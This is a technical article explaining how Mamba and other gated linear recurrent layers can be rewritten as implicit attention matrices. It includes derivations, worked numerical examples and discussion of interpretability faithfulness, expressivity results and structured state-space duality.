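# Reading Mamba and Gated Linear RNNs as Implicit Attention Matrices

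## Recurrent layers, attention and what a faithful map would show

Mamba is a neural network architecture for sequences such as text, audio and DNA. Gu and Dao (2023) proposed it in *Mamba* as an alternative to the Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. Both architectures process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and must move information from earlier tokens to later ones. A Transformer does this with attention, which computes a weight for every pair of tokens. These weights form a matrix that can be displayed as a heat map. Mamba instead carries a fixed-size state from token to token and computes no such matrix.

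Mamba does not compute attention maps, but Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) derived them in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* by rewriting its recurrence as a matrix of token-to-token weights. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024) extended the method to RWKV, Griffin and other recurrent models in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*. It is not obvious what a map derived this way shows about the model.

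### Softmax attention and its weights

The standard form of attention comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of query $i$ with key $j$, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. In a model that predicts each token from the ones before it, a causal mask sets the score to minus infinity whenever $j$ comes after $i$. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

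$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad y_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j .$$

A weight of 0.7 in row $i$, column $j$ means 70% of the mixture at token $i$ comes from the value of token $j$. Each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel (eight in the original Transformer), and each head has its own matrix.

Attention weights are easy to read as a map of which tokens the model used. Each pair of tokens has one weight, the weights in a row add up to one, and the layer uses them to mix its inputs. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might have the side benefit of making models easier to interpret, and they found heads whose weights seemed to follow the syntax and meaning of a sentence. Many later explanation methods start from the same matrices. Researchers dispute whether attention weights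 explain a model's output, and Wolf and colleagues grant that attention is not explanatory in itself.

Attention has a weight for every pair of tokens, so computation grows with the square of the sequence length. During generation, the model must also keep the key and value of every earlier token in a cache that grows with the text.

### From a linear recurrence to a selective one

A recurrent layer avoids the cache by folding everything it has read into a state. In the simplest linear case the state is a single number $h_t$:

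$$h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + b\,x_t,\qquad y_t = c\,h_t .$$

Here $a$ is the decay, $b$ the input weight and $c$ the readout weight. Older recurrent networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory) pass the state through a nonlinear function at every step. This layer only scales the state and adds to it, which makes the recurrence linear. The layer needs the same amount of memory however long the text gets.

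With constant $a$, $b$ and $c$, token $j$ has weight $c\,a^{t-j}\,b$ in output $t$. That weight depends on how far back the token is, not on its content. Gu and Dao demonstrated the problem on Selective Copying, a synthetic task in which a model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random distances among filler. A network built on S4, an earlier state-space layer with constant coefficients, reached 18.3% accuracy, while the same network with their token-dependent layer reached 97.0%.

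Gating is the older name for this kind of token dependence. A minimal gated recurrence computes a number $g_t$ between 0 and 1 from the current token and uses it to blend old and new:

$$h_t=(1-g_t)\,h_{t-1}+g_t\,x_t .$$

When $g_t$ is close to 1, the token overwrites the state, and when it is close to 0, the state carries over unchanged. In an LSTM the gates also depend on the previous state. De, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Griffin*, removed that dependence from their recurrent layer so that hardware could compute the layer efficiently. This also matters for maps, because if the gates depend only on the tokens, one can compute them all first and then unroll the remaining linear update into a matrix. Here, "gated linear recurrence" means any layer of this type, and "coefficients" means the token-dependent quantities that control it.

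Mamba's gated linear recurrence is the selective state-space model, or S6. It treats each channel (each coordinate of the token vectors) separately and gives it a state $h_t$ of $N$ numbers. For one channel with input $x_t$,

$$h_t=\bar A_t h_{t-1}+\bar B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t h_t,\qquad \bar A_t=\exp(\Delta_t A),\qquad \bar B_t=\Delta_t B_t .$$

The layer computes $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the whole token vector with learned linear maps, then applies the softplus function to make $\Delta_t$ positive. The matrix $A$ is learned, diagonal and the same for every token. Its diagonal entries are negative, so each diagonal entry of $\bar A_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and is the fraction of one state number kept at that step.

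Selection depends mostly on the step size $\Delta_t$. If an entry of $A$ is −1, a token with $\Delta_t=0.1$ leaves about 90% of the state in place and enters with weight $0.1\,B_t$, whereas a token with $\Delta_t=3$ leaves about 5% and enters with weight $3\,B_t$. $B_t$ sets how much of the token goes into each of the $N$ state numbers, and $C_t$ sets how those numbers combine into the output. Gu and Dao kept $A$ constant across tokens because it acts only through the product $\Delta_t A$, so the decay already varies with the token through $\Delta_t$.

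The Mamba paper computes $\bar B_t$ with a formula known as zero-order hold, but the released code uses the simpler $\Delta_t B_t$, as Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Mamba-3*. Ali and colleagues also use the simpler expression. Gu and Dao proved that S6 reduces exactly to the minimal gate above when $N=1$, $A=-1$ and $B=1$, but their proof relies on zero-order hold, under which the input weight is $1-\exp(-\Delta_t)$. The two formulas give similar weights for $\Delta_t=0.1$ (0.095 and 0.1) but very different ones for $\Delta_t=3$ (0.95 and 3). A gate whose weights on the old state and the new input sum to one is therefore an idealization of the released models, and a matrix meant to match their outputs has to use the formula in the code.

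Wolf and colleagues count S6 as attention because its coefficients depend on the tokens. They define an attention layer as one whose outputs are linear combinations of token values, with weights that depend on the input. The definition does not require softmax. S4 also has a matrix form, but the matrix is the same for every text, so S4 does not count as attention.

### The Mamba block and its relatives

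The recurrence is part of a larger block with two branches. Each branch starts with a linear projection that widens the token vectors (by a factor of two in Gu and Dao's experiments). The main branch uses a short causal convolution to replace each vector with a weighted sum of itself and the vectors of the few tokens before it. It then applies SiLU, an activation function that multiplies a number by its own sigmoid, followed by the selective recurrence. The second branch applies only SiLU after its projection. The block multiplies the outputs of the two branches entry by entry, so the second branch acts as an output gate, and a final linear projection returns the result to the original width. A full model stacks dozens of these blocks, with normalization and skip connections between them.

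Only the convolution and the recurrence move information between tokens. The output gate rescales what has already reached a token, and Gu and Dao argue that this is no substitute for selection. Their Selective Copying results support this, since the complete Mamba block scored 56.4% with S4 inside it and 99.8% with S6. Because the convolution comes before the recurrence, the coefficients at a token also depend slightly on its immediate neighbours.

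Several other architectures follow the same plan. Mamba-2 keeps Mamba's recurrence but simplifies the decay, so that at each step all the numbers in a head's state shrink by the same factor. Griffin alternates two blocks of a gated linear recurrence with one block of local attention, which covers only a window of recent tokens (1,024 by default). An earlier form of RWKV computed a normalized average of past values, with weights that combined a key for each token with a fixed rate of decay. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents the seventh version.

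Layers of this kind are now common in large language models, mostly in hybrids that keep some attention. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 108-layer hybrid of Mamba and attention with 550 billion parameters and a million-token context. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), an earlier overview of the model family, explains that it uses only a few attention layers because their cache keeps growing during generation, while a Mamba-2 layer stores a constant amount. Qwen3.8-27B has 64 layers, and according to *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) three of every four are Gated DeltaNet, another linear recurrence. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) also puts the ratio of linear to full attention layers in Kimi Linear at about three to one, and Jamba has seven Mamba layers for each attention layer.

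Models without attention are rarer at this scale. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) examines retrieval failures in two Mamba-2 language models, NVIDIA's with 8 billion parameters and Mistral's with 7.3 billion. Such failures help explain why hybrid models include attention. In *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling*, Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025) survey applications in language, speech, vision and time series, and conclude that attention keeps an advantage on tasks that require exact retrieval.

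The hybrids have softmax attention matrices in only some of their layers, 16 out of 64 in Qwen3.8-27B. This matters for methods that use attention weights. *TokenGate* (2026), a method for dropping unneeded tokens from a prompt, has a component that biases attention scores, which the Gated DeltaNet layers of the smaller Qwen3.5-2B don't have. Implicit attention matrices could fill this gap if people are interpreting them correctly.

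### Three readings of a map

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two easily confused qualities of an explanation, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects how the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. If a model labels a photograph "dog" and the map highlights the dog, the map is plausible even if the model relied on the grass.

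Even a useful map can be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust the model's answer when punctuation is highlighted, but the maps would not reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness and that "inherently interpretable" mechanisms, including attention, need testing like any other. They also want faithfulness graded by how far an explanation can be trusted for a given model, task or kind of input, because every explanation simplifies and will therefore fail on some input.

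The least demanding standard for a faithful map of Mamba is that it reproduce the arithmetic of one layer. Entry $(i,j)$ is then the factor by which the layer multiplied input $j$ in computing output $i$, and the test is whether multiplying the matrix by the inputs gives the layer's outputs. Algebra and numerical checks can settle this almost completely. A map that passes may still be a poor guide to the model's answer, because the next layer can discard what this one passed on. The matrix also takes the coefficients as given, although they depend on the tokens.

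Most people who look at a heat map want it to rank the inputs by their importance to the final output. Jacovi and Goldberg treat such a map as a claim that can be tested by erasure. If the ranking is right, removing the top-ranked tokens should change the prediction, and removing the bottom-ranked ones should not. Deletion and insertion tests work this way. The ranking can also be checked on tasks where the relevant tokens are known in advance. One weakness of erasure is that it assumes the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg describe without endorsing. A ranking can also be right even if every layer's weights are wrong, because it doesn't describe the route the information took.

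On the most demanding reading, the map shows causal information flow, meaning that the content of token $j$ reached token $i$ through this layer and that the output would have been different if it had not. Only an intervention inside the model can test this. In a knockout, for example, researchers set chosen token-to-token weights to zero during a forward pass and measure the change in the prediction.

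Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, instead substituted hidden states in twelve models, including hybrids and ordinary Transformers. In one example, the prompt contains the facts that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, followed by a question about where the ball is. To answer, a model has to identify Alice as the owner and use her name as a key to look up the garden. They copied the hidden state at the last token of one story into another story. The stories were arranged so that the key, the original answer and the position of the original fact each corresponded to a different place, and the researchers recorded which place became more likely.

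Nemotron-H is a hybrid with attention in 4 of its 28 token-mixing layers. Those four layers accounted for 95% of the step from key to answer, while recurrent layers carried the key to them. Recurrent layers also influenced the answer in four of seven hybrids, where writing a different fact into the recurrent memory after the last attention layer multiplied the odds of answering with that fact by 1.3 to 2.7.

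In all twelve models, a linear probe (a simple predictor fitted to the hidden states) could still recover the key after the layer at which the key's influence on the answer dropped. In the three hybrids where that layer was the last attention layer, the rest of the computation no longer used the key at all to find the answer, although the information was still present. A map that correctly traces where a token's content went can therefore still be wrong about whether that content mattered there.

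## Unrolling a selective scan into a matrix of token weights

Once a selective SSM has computed its coefficients for a text, the rest of its work is linear, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs up to that point. Ali and colleagues found the weights by writing out the recurrence from the first token. For one channel, with an empty state at the start ($h_0=0$), the first two steps are

$$h_1=\bar B_1x_1,\qquad y_1=C_1\bar B_1x_1,$$
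$$h_2=\bar A_2\bar B_1x_1+\bar B_2x_2,\qquad y_2=C_2\bar A_2\bar B_1x_1+C_2\bar B_2x_2 .$$

By the second step, token 1 has gone through one decay, and every later step multiplies it by one more. The output at token $i$ is therefore

$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,x_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=C_i\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}\bar A_k\Big)\bar B_j .$$

The product starts at $j+1$ because step $j$ shrinks the old state before it adds token $j$. The product is empty on the diagonal, which leaves $C_i\bar B_i$, and entries above the diagonal are zero because no token can affect an earlier output. Together these entries form the scan-only matrix. Its inputs $x_j$ are the values entering the scan, after the short convolution and before the output gate.

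Because $\bar A_k$ is diagonal, the $N$ coordinates of the state never mix, and each entry splits into a sum over them:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\sum_{m=1}^{N}C_i[m]\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}\bar A_k[m]\Big)\bar B_j[m].$$

Each term is the product of how strongly token $j$ was written into coordinate $m$, the fraction that remains at token $i$, and the weight of that coordinate in output $i$.

This derivation is exact. With the coefficients held at their computed values, multiplying the matrix by the inputs gives the scan's outputs, up to rounding. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) uses the term "matrix transformation" for any sequence layer that can be written this way. Softmax attention is another example.

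### Three tokens worked by hand

Take one channel with two state coordinates and these values:

| Token | $x_t$ | $\bar A_t$ | $\bar B_t$ | $C_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | not used | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | (0.5, 0.9) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 3 | 3 | (0.2, 0.8) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |

For the weight of token 1 in output 3, start with what token 1 writes, which is 1 in each coordinate. By token 3 the first coordinate has kept $0.5\times0.2=0.1$ of it and the second $0.9\times0.8=0.72$. The readout $C_3$ adds the first and subtracts the second, so the weight is $0.1-0.72=-0.62$. The full matrix, split into its two coordinates, is

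$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&1&0\\0.1&0.2&0\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0.9&0&0\\-0.72&0&-1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\1.4&1&0\\-0.62&0.2&-1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the matrix by the inputs $(2,1,3)$ gives the outputs 2, 3.8 and −4.04. The recurrence gives the same outputs. Its states are $(2,2)$, then $(0.5\cdot2+1,\;0.9\cdot2)=(2,1.8)$, then $(0.2\cdot2,\;0.8\cdot1.8+3)=(0.4,4.44)$, and the readouts are $2$, $2+1.8=3.8$ and $0.4-4.44=-4.04$.

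The rows sum to 1, 2.4 and −1.42, and two of the entries are negative. Unlike softmax weights, weights such as 1.4 and −0.62 can't be read as shares of a total. A negative weight means increasing the input lowers the output. Heat maps can hide the sign. Ali and colleagues plotted the absolute values of the Mamba matrices, rescaled to a common range, so entries of −1 and 1 get the same shade.

Small entries also need careful interpretation, since even a zero means only that the token did not contribute to that output through this channel. If $C_3$ were $(7.2,-1)$, the weight of token 1 in output 3 would be $0.72-0.72=0$. Token 1 would still be present in both state coordinates, and a fourth token with a different readout could recover it.

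The decays in the example vary a little more freely than S6 allows. In S6, a single step size sets both decays of a channel at each token, so if token 2 has decays of 0.5 and 0.9, a token with a first decay of 0.2 must have a second decay of about 0.78. The unrolling doesn't need this restriction and works for any gated linear recurrence with a diagonal decay.

### Queries, keys and accumulated decay

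Putting S6's formulas for the coefficients into the entry turns the product of exponentials into the exponential of a sum:

$$\alpha_{ij}=C_i\,\exp\Big(A\sum_{k=j+1}^{i}\Delta_k\Big)\,\Delta_jB_j .$$

Ali and colleagues interpret the three factors as a query, a history term and a key. The query $C_i$ depends on token $i$, and the key $\Delta_jB_j$ depends on token $j$. The history term is the accumulated decay, which depends on tokens $j+1$ through $i$. In softmax attention, the score of a pair depends on the query and key of those two tokens, and other tokens affect the weight only through the normalization of the row. In S6, a single token with a large step size can bring the weights of all earlier tokens close to zero, both in its own output and in all later outputs.

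This is how a selective model can keep documents separate when they share a training sequence. Gu and Dao point out that a transformer needs a special attention mask for this, whereas a selective SSM can reset its state at the boundary. In the scan-only matrix, a reset appears as a block of near-zero entries below and to the left of the boundary. In the example, setting $\bar A_3$ to zero changes the last row from $(-0.62,0.2,-1)$ to $(0,0,-1)$.

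The 2024 preprint by Ali and colleagues mistakenly prints $A$ as a multiplier outside the exponential. The 2025 conference version correctly puts it inside. With $A=-1$ and step sizes that add up to 0.5, the correct factor is $e^{-0.5}\approx0.61$. The preprint's expression would give $-e^{0.5}\approx-1.65$, which has the wrong sign and grows in magnitude with distance.

Each state coordinate has its own entry of $A$, so it decays at its own rate. Gu and Dao's default starting values are −1, −2, −3, and so on. With an accumulated step size of 0.5, the first coordinate keeps 61% of a token's contribution and the tenth keeps 0.7%. One channel can therefore combine information from several time spans. In Mamba-2, all coordinates of a head share one decay, so the history term is a single number that multiplies the query-key product.

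Ali and colleagues simplify the formula further by replacing softplus with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. The sum then runs only over tokens whose step size has a positive input. This makes the expression easier to read, but it is an approximation whose error can build up. Softplus turns an input of −3 into a step size of about 0.049. With $A=-1$, a hundred such tokens leave less than 1% of the earlier state, while under ReLU the state would not decay at all. Negative inputs are not unusual, because Gu and Dao start training with a bias between about −6.9 and −2.3 so that softplus returns between 0.001 and 0.1. Under ReLU, any token that didn't push the input above zero would have a key of zero and be missing from the map. Ali and colleagues used the exact formula to extract the matrices for their experiments.

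### Counting the matrices

A transformer layer has one attention matrix per head. A Mamba layer with $D$ channels has $D$ scan-only matrices, or $DN$ if one counts each state coordinate separately, as Ali and colleagues do. They compare two small image classifiers, Vision Mamba-Tiny with 384 channels and the transformer DeiT-Tiny with 3 heads. The ratio of matrices per layer is $128N$, which they round to $100N$ and describe as three orders of magnitude.

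The ratio overstates the number of distinct patterns. In S6, all channels of a layer use the same $B_t$ and $C_t$ and differ only in their step sizes and in $A$, so the maps of a layer follow a common pattern, as Ali and colleagues note. Mamba also applies each matrix to only one number per token, while an attention head applies its matrix to a whole vector of values. Dao and Gu describe this as a head dimension of 1 in Mamba, compared with 64 or 128 in Mamba-2, where that many channels share a matrix. This sharing reduces the number of matrices by the same factor without narrowing the layer.

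The number of matrices is still a practical problem, since the number of entries in each grows with the square of the text length. But explaining a classifier takes only one row per matrix, the row for the token whose output is used for the prediction. To compute that row, one starts at the diagonal and moves left, multiplying a running product by one more decay at each step. For a text of length $L$, this takes on the order of $DLN$ operations per layer, instead of the $DL^2N$ needed when every product is computed from scratch.

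### Fixed and input-dependent mixing

Ali and colleagues prove a theorem that classifies state-space layers by what their matrices depend on. S4 counts as fixed mixing because its weights depend only on the distance between tokens. The related layers DSS and S5 are also fixed mixing. S5 passes whole vectors through its state, so each weight is a small matrix, but these matrices are also fixed.

GSS (a gated state-space layer) and Hyena (which uses a long convolution instead of a recurrence) multiply the result at each token by a factor computed from that token. This gate scales a whole row of the matrix without changing the ratio between any two entries, so it can't use the content of tokens 2 and 5 to change their relative weights in the output at token 9. In S6, the weights within a row depend on the tokens. S6 therefore has a "data-controlled non-diagonal mixer" (the theorem's term), as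 does softmax attention.

The proof follows directly from the formulas, with a Hyena layer treated as a single round of convolution and gating. Gates on both sides of the convolution would make the distinction less clear. H3, an earlier design that Gu and Dao describe as a state-space layer between two gates, has weights of roughly the form $g_i\,\kappa_{i-j}\,g'_j$, where $\kappa_{i-j}$ is the fixed weight for the distance and each $g$ is a gate. Such a weight depends on tokens $i$ and $j$, but not on the tokens between them.

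The difference matters on the Selective Copying task. Gu and Dao report 57.0% accuracy for H3 and 30.1% for Hyena, against 99.7% for the H3 architecture with S6 inside it. Ali and colleagues hypothesize that input-dependent mixing is crucial for learning a task from examples in the prompt.

### One channel against one attention head

Ali and colleagues also compare what the two kinds of layer can compute. They prove, for simplified versions of the layers, that one S6 channel can express every function that a single attention head can, as well as some that the head cannot.

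For the first half, they set every decay to 1. The entry then becomes $C_i\bar B_j$, the product of a query and a key. This is causal attention without softmax, usually called linear attention. They justify leaving out softmax by arguing that it normalizes values and does not add expressiveness. *On the Expressivity of Selective State-Space Layers* (Cohen-Karlik, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with two of the same authors, restates the result for causal linear attention only and supplies the value matrix with a linear layer after the scan.

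The proof also doesn't account for how S6 computes its coefficients. In the real layer, a decay of exactly 1 requires a step size of zero, which would also stop the token from entering the state. For texts of any fixed length, a tiny step size with a correspondingly large $B_t$ can approximate a decay of 1 arbitrarily well while still letting the token in, so this is a minor gap, unlike the serious one involving softmax.

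In *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, Mongaras and Larson (2025) expand the exponential in softmax as a power series and find that linear attention is the first-order term, so the proof leaves out the higher-order terms. The term of order $n$ is also a recurrence, but its state has to track every product of $n$ key coordinates. For keys of length 64, that is 4,096 products at second order and 262,144 at third. When they replaced the softmax denominator with a vector norm in language models of about 300 million parameters, the training loss followed that of normal softmax attention. So the exact normalization is dispensable, but the exponential adds interactions that a single linear-attention state lacks.

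*Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that a one-layer softmax network with two heads can reach the lowest possible error on a task with data from two Gaussian clusters. It also proves that no network of linear attention layers can do so, however many heads it has. These results don't cover S6, whose decays depend on the input, but they show that softmax does more than normalize.

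*Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit that does cover S6. In its index lookup task, a model reads $L$ symbols and then a position, and must output the symbol at that position. A one-layer softmax transformer can do this with a width that grows only with the logarithm of $L$. It gives the positions nearly orthogonal vectors and uses softmax to put at least three quarters of the weight on the right position. A recurrent model receives the position only after reading the symbols, so its state has to hold all of them. A channel with 16 state numbers of 16 bits each stores 256 bits, so it must fail on some longer binary strings. Adding channels raises this limit but doesn't remove it. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) similarly proves that a two-layer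 transformer can copy strings of exponential length, which a model with a fixed-size state can't do.

The first half of the theorem therefore holds for linear attention and fails for softmax attention, at least for numbers of finite precision.

For the second half, Ali and colleagues use a counting task. At each position in a string of zeros and ones, the layer must output the length of the current run of ones, so 1, 1, 0, 1 should give 1, 2, 0, 1. The recurrence in the preprint is $h_t=h_{t-1}+x_t$, which never resets, so 1, 0, 1 gives 1, 1, 2 instead of 1, 0, 1. The version published at the ACL conference in 2025 has the same recurrence.

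The mistake is in that line and not in the idea. The parameter values stated just before it make the decay equal to $x_t$, which gives

$$h_t=x_t\,h_{t-1}+x_t .$$

A zero now clears the state and a one adds to it, which solves the task. The scan-only matrix of this layer has a triangle of ones for each run and zeros elsewhere, so each row sums to the count. S6 can only approximate these weights, because its decays never reach 0 or 1.

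The other part of the argument, that an attention head can't count runs, assumes an unusual head that takes single numbers as tokens and has no information about position. At the third token, such a head gives the same output for 0, 1, 1 as for 1, 0, 1, since the first two tokens have only swapped places, but the correct counts are 2 and 1. The contradiction follows from the missing position information alone, and practical transformers have that information.

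Cohen-Karlik and colleagues trained small networks on the same task with 20-bit strings, and did give the attention layers softmax and positional encoding. One S6 layer with two channels and 35 parameters reached 84.8% accuracy, and two layers reached 97.1%. The best attention network, with four layers and 380 parameters, reached 55.8%. These networks had no feedforward layers, and poor accuracy after training doesn't prove that no suitable weights exist. But a lack of positional encoding clearly doesn't fully explain the advantage of S6 on this task.

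They attribute the advantage to the decays of all intervening tokens multiplying together. If one treats the decay as a linear function of the token, the output of an S6 channel after $L$ tokens is a polynomial of degree up to $L+2$. One layer of linear attention reaches degree 3, and each further layer can at most triple the degree, so linear attention needs at least seven layers to match a single S6 channel on 1,000 tokens. They extend the argument to softmax by replacing the exponential with a polynomial of fixed degree and again treating the normalization as secondary, so the extension relies on approximation and doesn't prove the result.

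Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that checking whether brackets balance up to a fixed nesting depth requires a one-layer softmax transformer whose size grows linearly with the length of the string, while a recurrent model of constant size is enough. Their definition of a recurrent model allows any update rule, however, so the result doesn't establish that S6 can do it.

The ACL version keeps the original theorem in its main text, but an appendix states more carefully that S6 is more expressive than causal linear attention and "not strictly less expressive" than softmax attention.

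## Which recurrences are proved equal to masked attention

An S6 channel computes linear attention when every decay is 1. Dao and Gu proved that the recurrence still closely matches attention when the decays vary from token to token, if all the numbers in a state shrink by the same factor at each step. They call this match structured state-space duality and built Mamba-2 on it. The original Mamba gives each number in the state its own decay, and the known results for such recurrences hold only under certain conditions.

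### Linear attention as a recurrence

In matrix form, linear attention is

$$Y=(L\circ QK^\top)V,$$

where row $t$ of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ holds the query, key and value of token $t$, and $\circ$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. $L$ is the causal mask, with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. Output $i$ is then the sum of $(q_i\cdot k_j)\,v_j$ over all tokens $j$ up to $i$. The query is the same in every term, so one can add up the rest first and apply the query at the end:

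$$S_i=S_{i-1}+k_i v_i^\top,\qquad y_i=S_i^\top q_i .$$

This is a recurrence with no decay. Its state $S_i$ has one row per key coordinate and one column per value coordinate, so with keys and values of length 64 it holds 4,096 numbers, however long the text is. Softmax attention can't be computed with a fixed-size state like this, because the exponential of a query-key product can't be written as a dot product between a finite-length function of the query and one of the key.

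Multiplying a sequence by the causal mask produces the running sum, which takes one addition per token. Dao and Gu observed that the whole computation stays fast with any mask that allows similarly fast multiplication, even if its nonzero entries aren't ones. They define structured masked attention as the formula above with any such mask. RetNet, an earlier recurrent model, fits the definition with $L_{ij}=\gamma^{\,i-j}$ for a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so a token's weight shrinks by the same factor at every step. Mamba-2 uses a mask that depends on the text.

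### A shared decay turns into a mask

Suppose the decay at token $t$ is a single number $a_t$ that multiplies the whole state (in matrix terms, a scalar times the identity). In the scan-only matrix, the product of decays is then an ordinary number, which can move to the front of each entry:

$$\alpha_{ij}=(a_i\,a_{i-1}\cdots a_{j+1})\;(C_i\cdot B_j).$$

The whole layer is therefore

$$Y=(L\circ CB^\top)X,\qquad L_{ij}=a_i\,a_{i-1}\cdots a_{j+1}\ \text{ for } i\ge j,$$

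with ones on the diagonal of $L$ and zeros above it. This is structured masked attention with the readout weights $C$ as queries, the input weights $B$ as keys and the inputs $X$ as values. The step size is part of $B$ here.

For a three-token case, take $a_2=0.5$ and $a_3=0.2$, with input weights $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and readout weights $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$. Then

$$\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&1&0\\0.1&0.2&1\end{bmatrix}}_{L}\circ\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}1&1&0\\2&1&1\\0&1&-1\end{bmatrix}}_{CB^\top}=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\1&1&0\\0&0.2&-1\end{bmatrix}.$$

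With inputs 2, 1 and 3, the matrix gives the outputs 2, 3 and −2.8. The recurrence passes through the states $(2,2)$, $(2,1)$ and $(0.4,3.2)$, and reading them out gives the same three outputs.

The input and readout weights are the same as in the three-token example for Mamba, where the second state coordinate had its own decays of 0.9 and 0.8. The weight of token 1 in output 3 is now 0, compared with −0.62 in that example. When all coordinates share a positive decay, the tokens between $j$ and $i$ can only shrink the weight, and its sign depends only on the query and the key. With separate decays, the tokens in between can also change the sign, because they shrink some coordinates more than others. An entry of a Mamba-2 matrix is easier to interpret than one of a Mamba matrix because it is a match between two tokens multiplied by the fraction that remains after the decay between them.

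### Semiseparable matrices and the converse theorem

The rank of a matrix is its maximum number of linearly independent rows. In a matrix of rank 1, every row is a multiple of a single row. A lower-triangular matrix is $N$-semiseparable if every block that lies on or below the diagonal has rank at most $N$. The mask in the example is 1-semiseparable because moving down one row within such a block multiplies the entries by the next decay. In the first two columns, for instance, row 2 is $(0.5,1)$ and row 3 is $(0.1,0.2)$, which is 0.2 times row 2.

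Any linear recurrence with $N$ state numbers produces an $N$-semiseparable matrix. To see why, choose a token $t$ and look at the weights of tokens up to $t$ in outputs from $t$ on. Each of these weights factors at $t$:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\big(C_i\,\bar A_i\cdots\bar A_{t+1}\big)\big(\bar A_t\cdots\bar A_{j+1}\,\bar B_j\big).$$

The left bracket depends on the output and the right bracket on the input, and each holds $N$ numbers. The block is therefore the product of a matrix with $N$ columns and a matrix with $N$ rows, so its rank is at most $N$. Somvanshi and colleagues use this bound to discuss why exact retrieval is hard for state-space models.

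Conversely, every $N$-semiseparable matrix comes from some recurrence with $N$ state numbers, as has long been known in the study of structured matrices. *On Structured State-Space Duality* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a constructive proof in the notation of state-space models. The constructed recurrence may need full matrices in place of diagonal decays, so Mamba could not necessarily run it.

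Dao and Gu also proved a converse. If structured masked attention can run as an autoregressive process of bounded order, that is, with bounded memory per step, then its mask must be semiseparable. The rank argument explains this result too. When every query and key is 1, the layer multiplies the values by $L$. Suppose the computation carries $k$ numbers from each step to the next, each a weighted sum of earlier inputs. Inputs before a given point can influence later outputs only through those $k$ numbers, so the block of $L$ that connects them has rank at most $k$. A block that reaches the diagonal can have rank $k+1$, because the current input also enters directly.

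The theorem allows masks of higher rank than Mamba-2's. A mask that admits only the last 1,024 tokens is also semiseparable, but its rank is 1,024 because the computation has to store each of those tokens separately.

### Two orders of computation

The duality gives two ways to compute the same outputs. Building the matrix $L\circ CB^\top$ and multiplying it by the inputs takes work proportional to the square of the text length $T$, while running the recurrence takes work proportional to $T$. Dao and Gu describe both as the same product of four arrays (queries, keys, values and mask), evaluated in different orders.

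The recurrence needs fewer operations, but graphics processors are much faster at large matrix multiplications than at step-by-step updates. Mamba-2 therefore cuts the text into chunks, uses the attention form inside each chunk, and passes a state from one chunk to the next. In the three-token example, a first chunk of two tokens ends with the state $(2,1)$. The decay at token 3 shrinks this state to $(0.4,0.2)$, and the readout of the shrunken state is 0.2. Token 3's own input adds −3, for a total of −2.8.

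Lahoti and colleagues count about $2TC(N+P)$ operations within chunks of length $C$ and $4TNP$ between chunks, where $P$ is the number of channels in a head. For 16,384 tokens and $C=N=P=64$, the total is about 0.54 billion. Treating the whole text as one chunk would take about 69 billion, half to build the matrix and half to multiply it by the inputs. Dao and Gu report that their implementation runs two to eight times faster than Mamba's scan and, at 16,000 tokens, six times faster than optimized softmax attention. Somvanshi and colleagues note that the comparison with Mamba's scan covers one layer on one processor, so a full model would gain less.

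Mamba-2 therefore computes part of its implicit attention matrix as it runs, rather than leaving all of it to be reconstructed afterwards. When the model processes a text in chunks, the software computes the blocks along the matrix's diagonal. Dao and Gu's example code uses chunks of 64 tokens. The software never computes the entries outside these blocks, because the state passed between chunks replaces them.

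### Separate decays need separate masks

In Mamba, each of the $N$ state numbers has its own decay, so no single number can move to the front of the entry. Hu and colleagues proved that the scan-only matrix is then a sum of $N$ masked attentions, one for each state coordinate:

$$M=\sum_{n=1}^{N}L^{(n)}\circ\big(c^{(n)}\,b^{(n)\top}\big).$$

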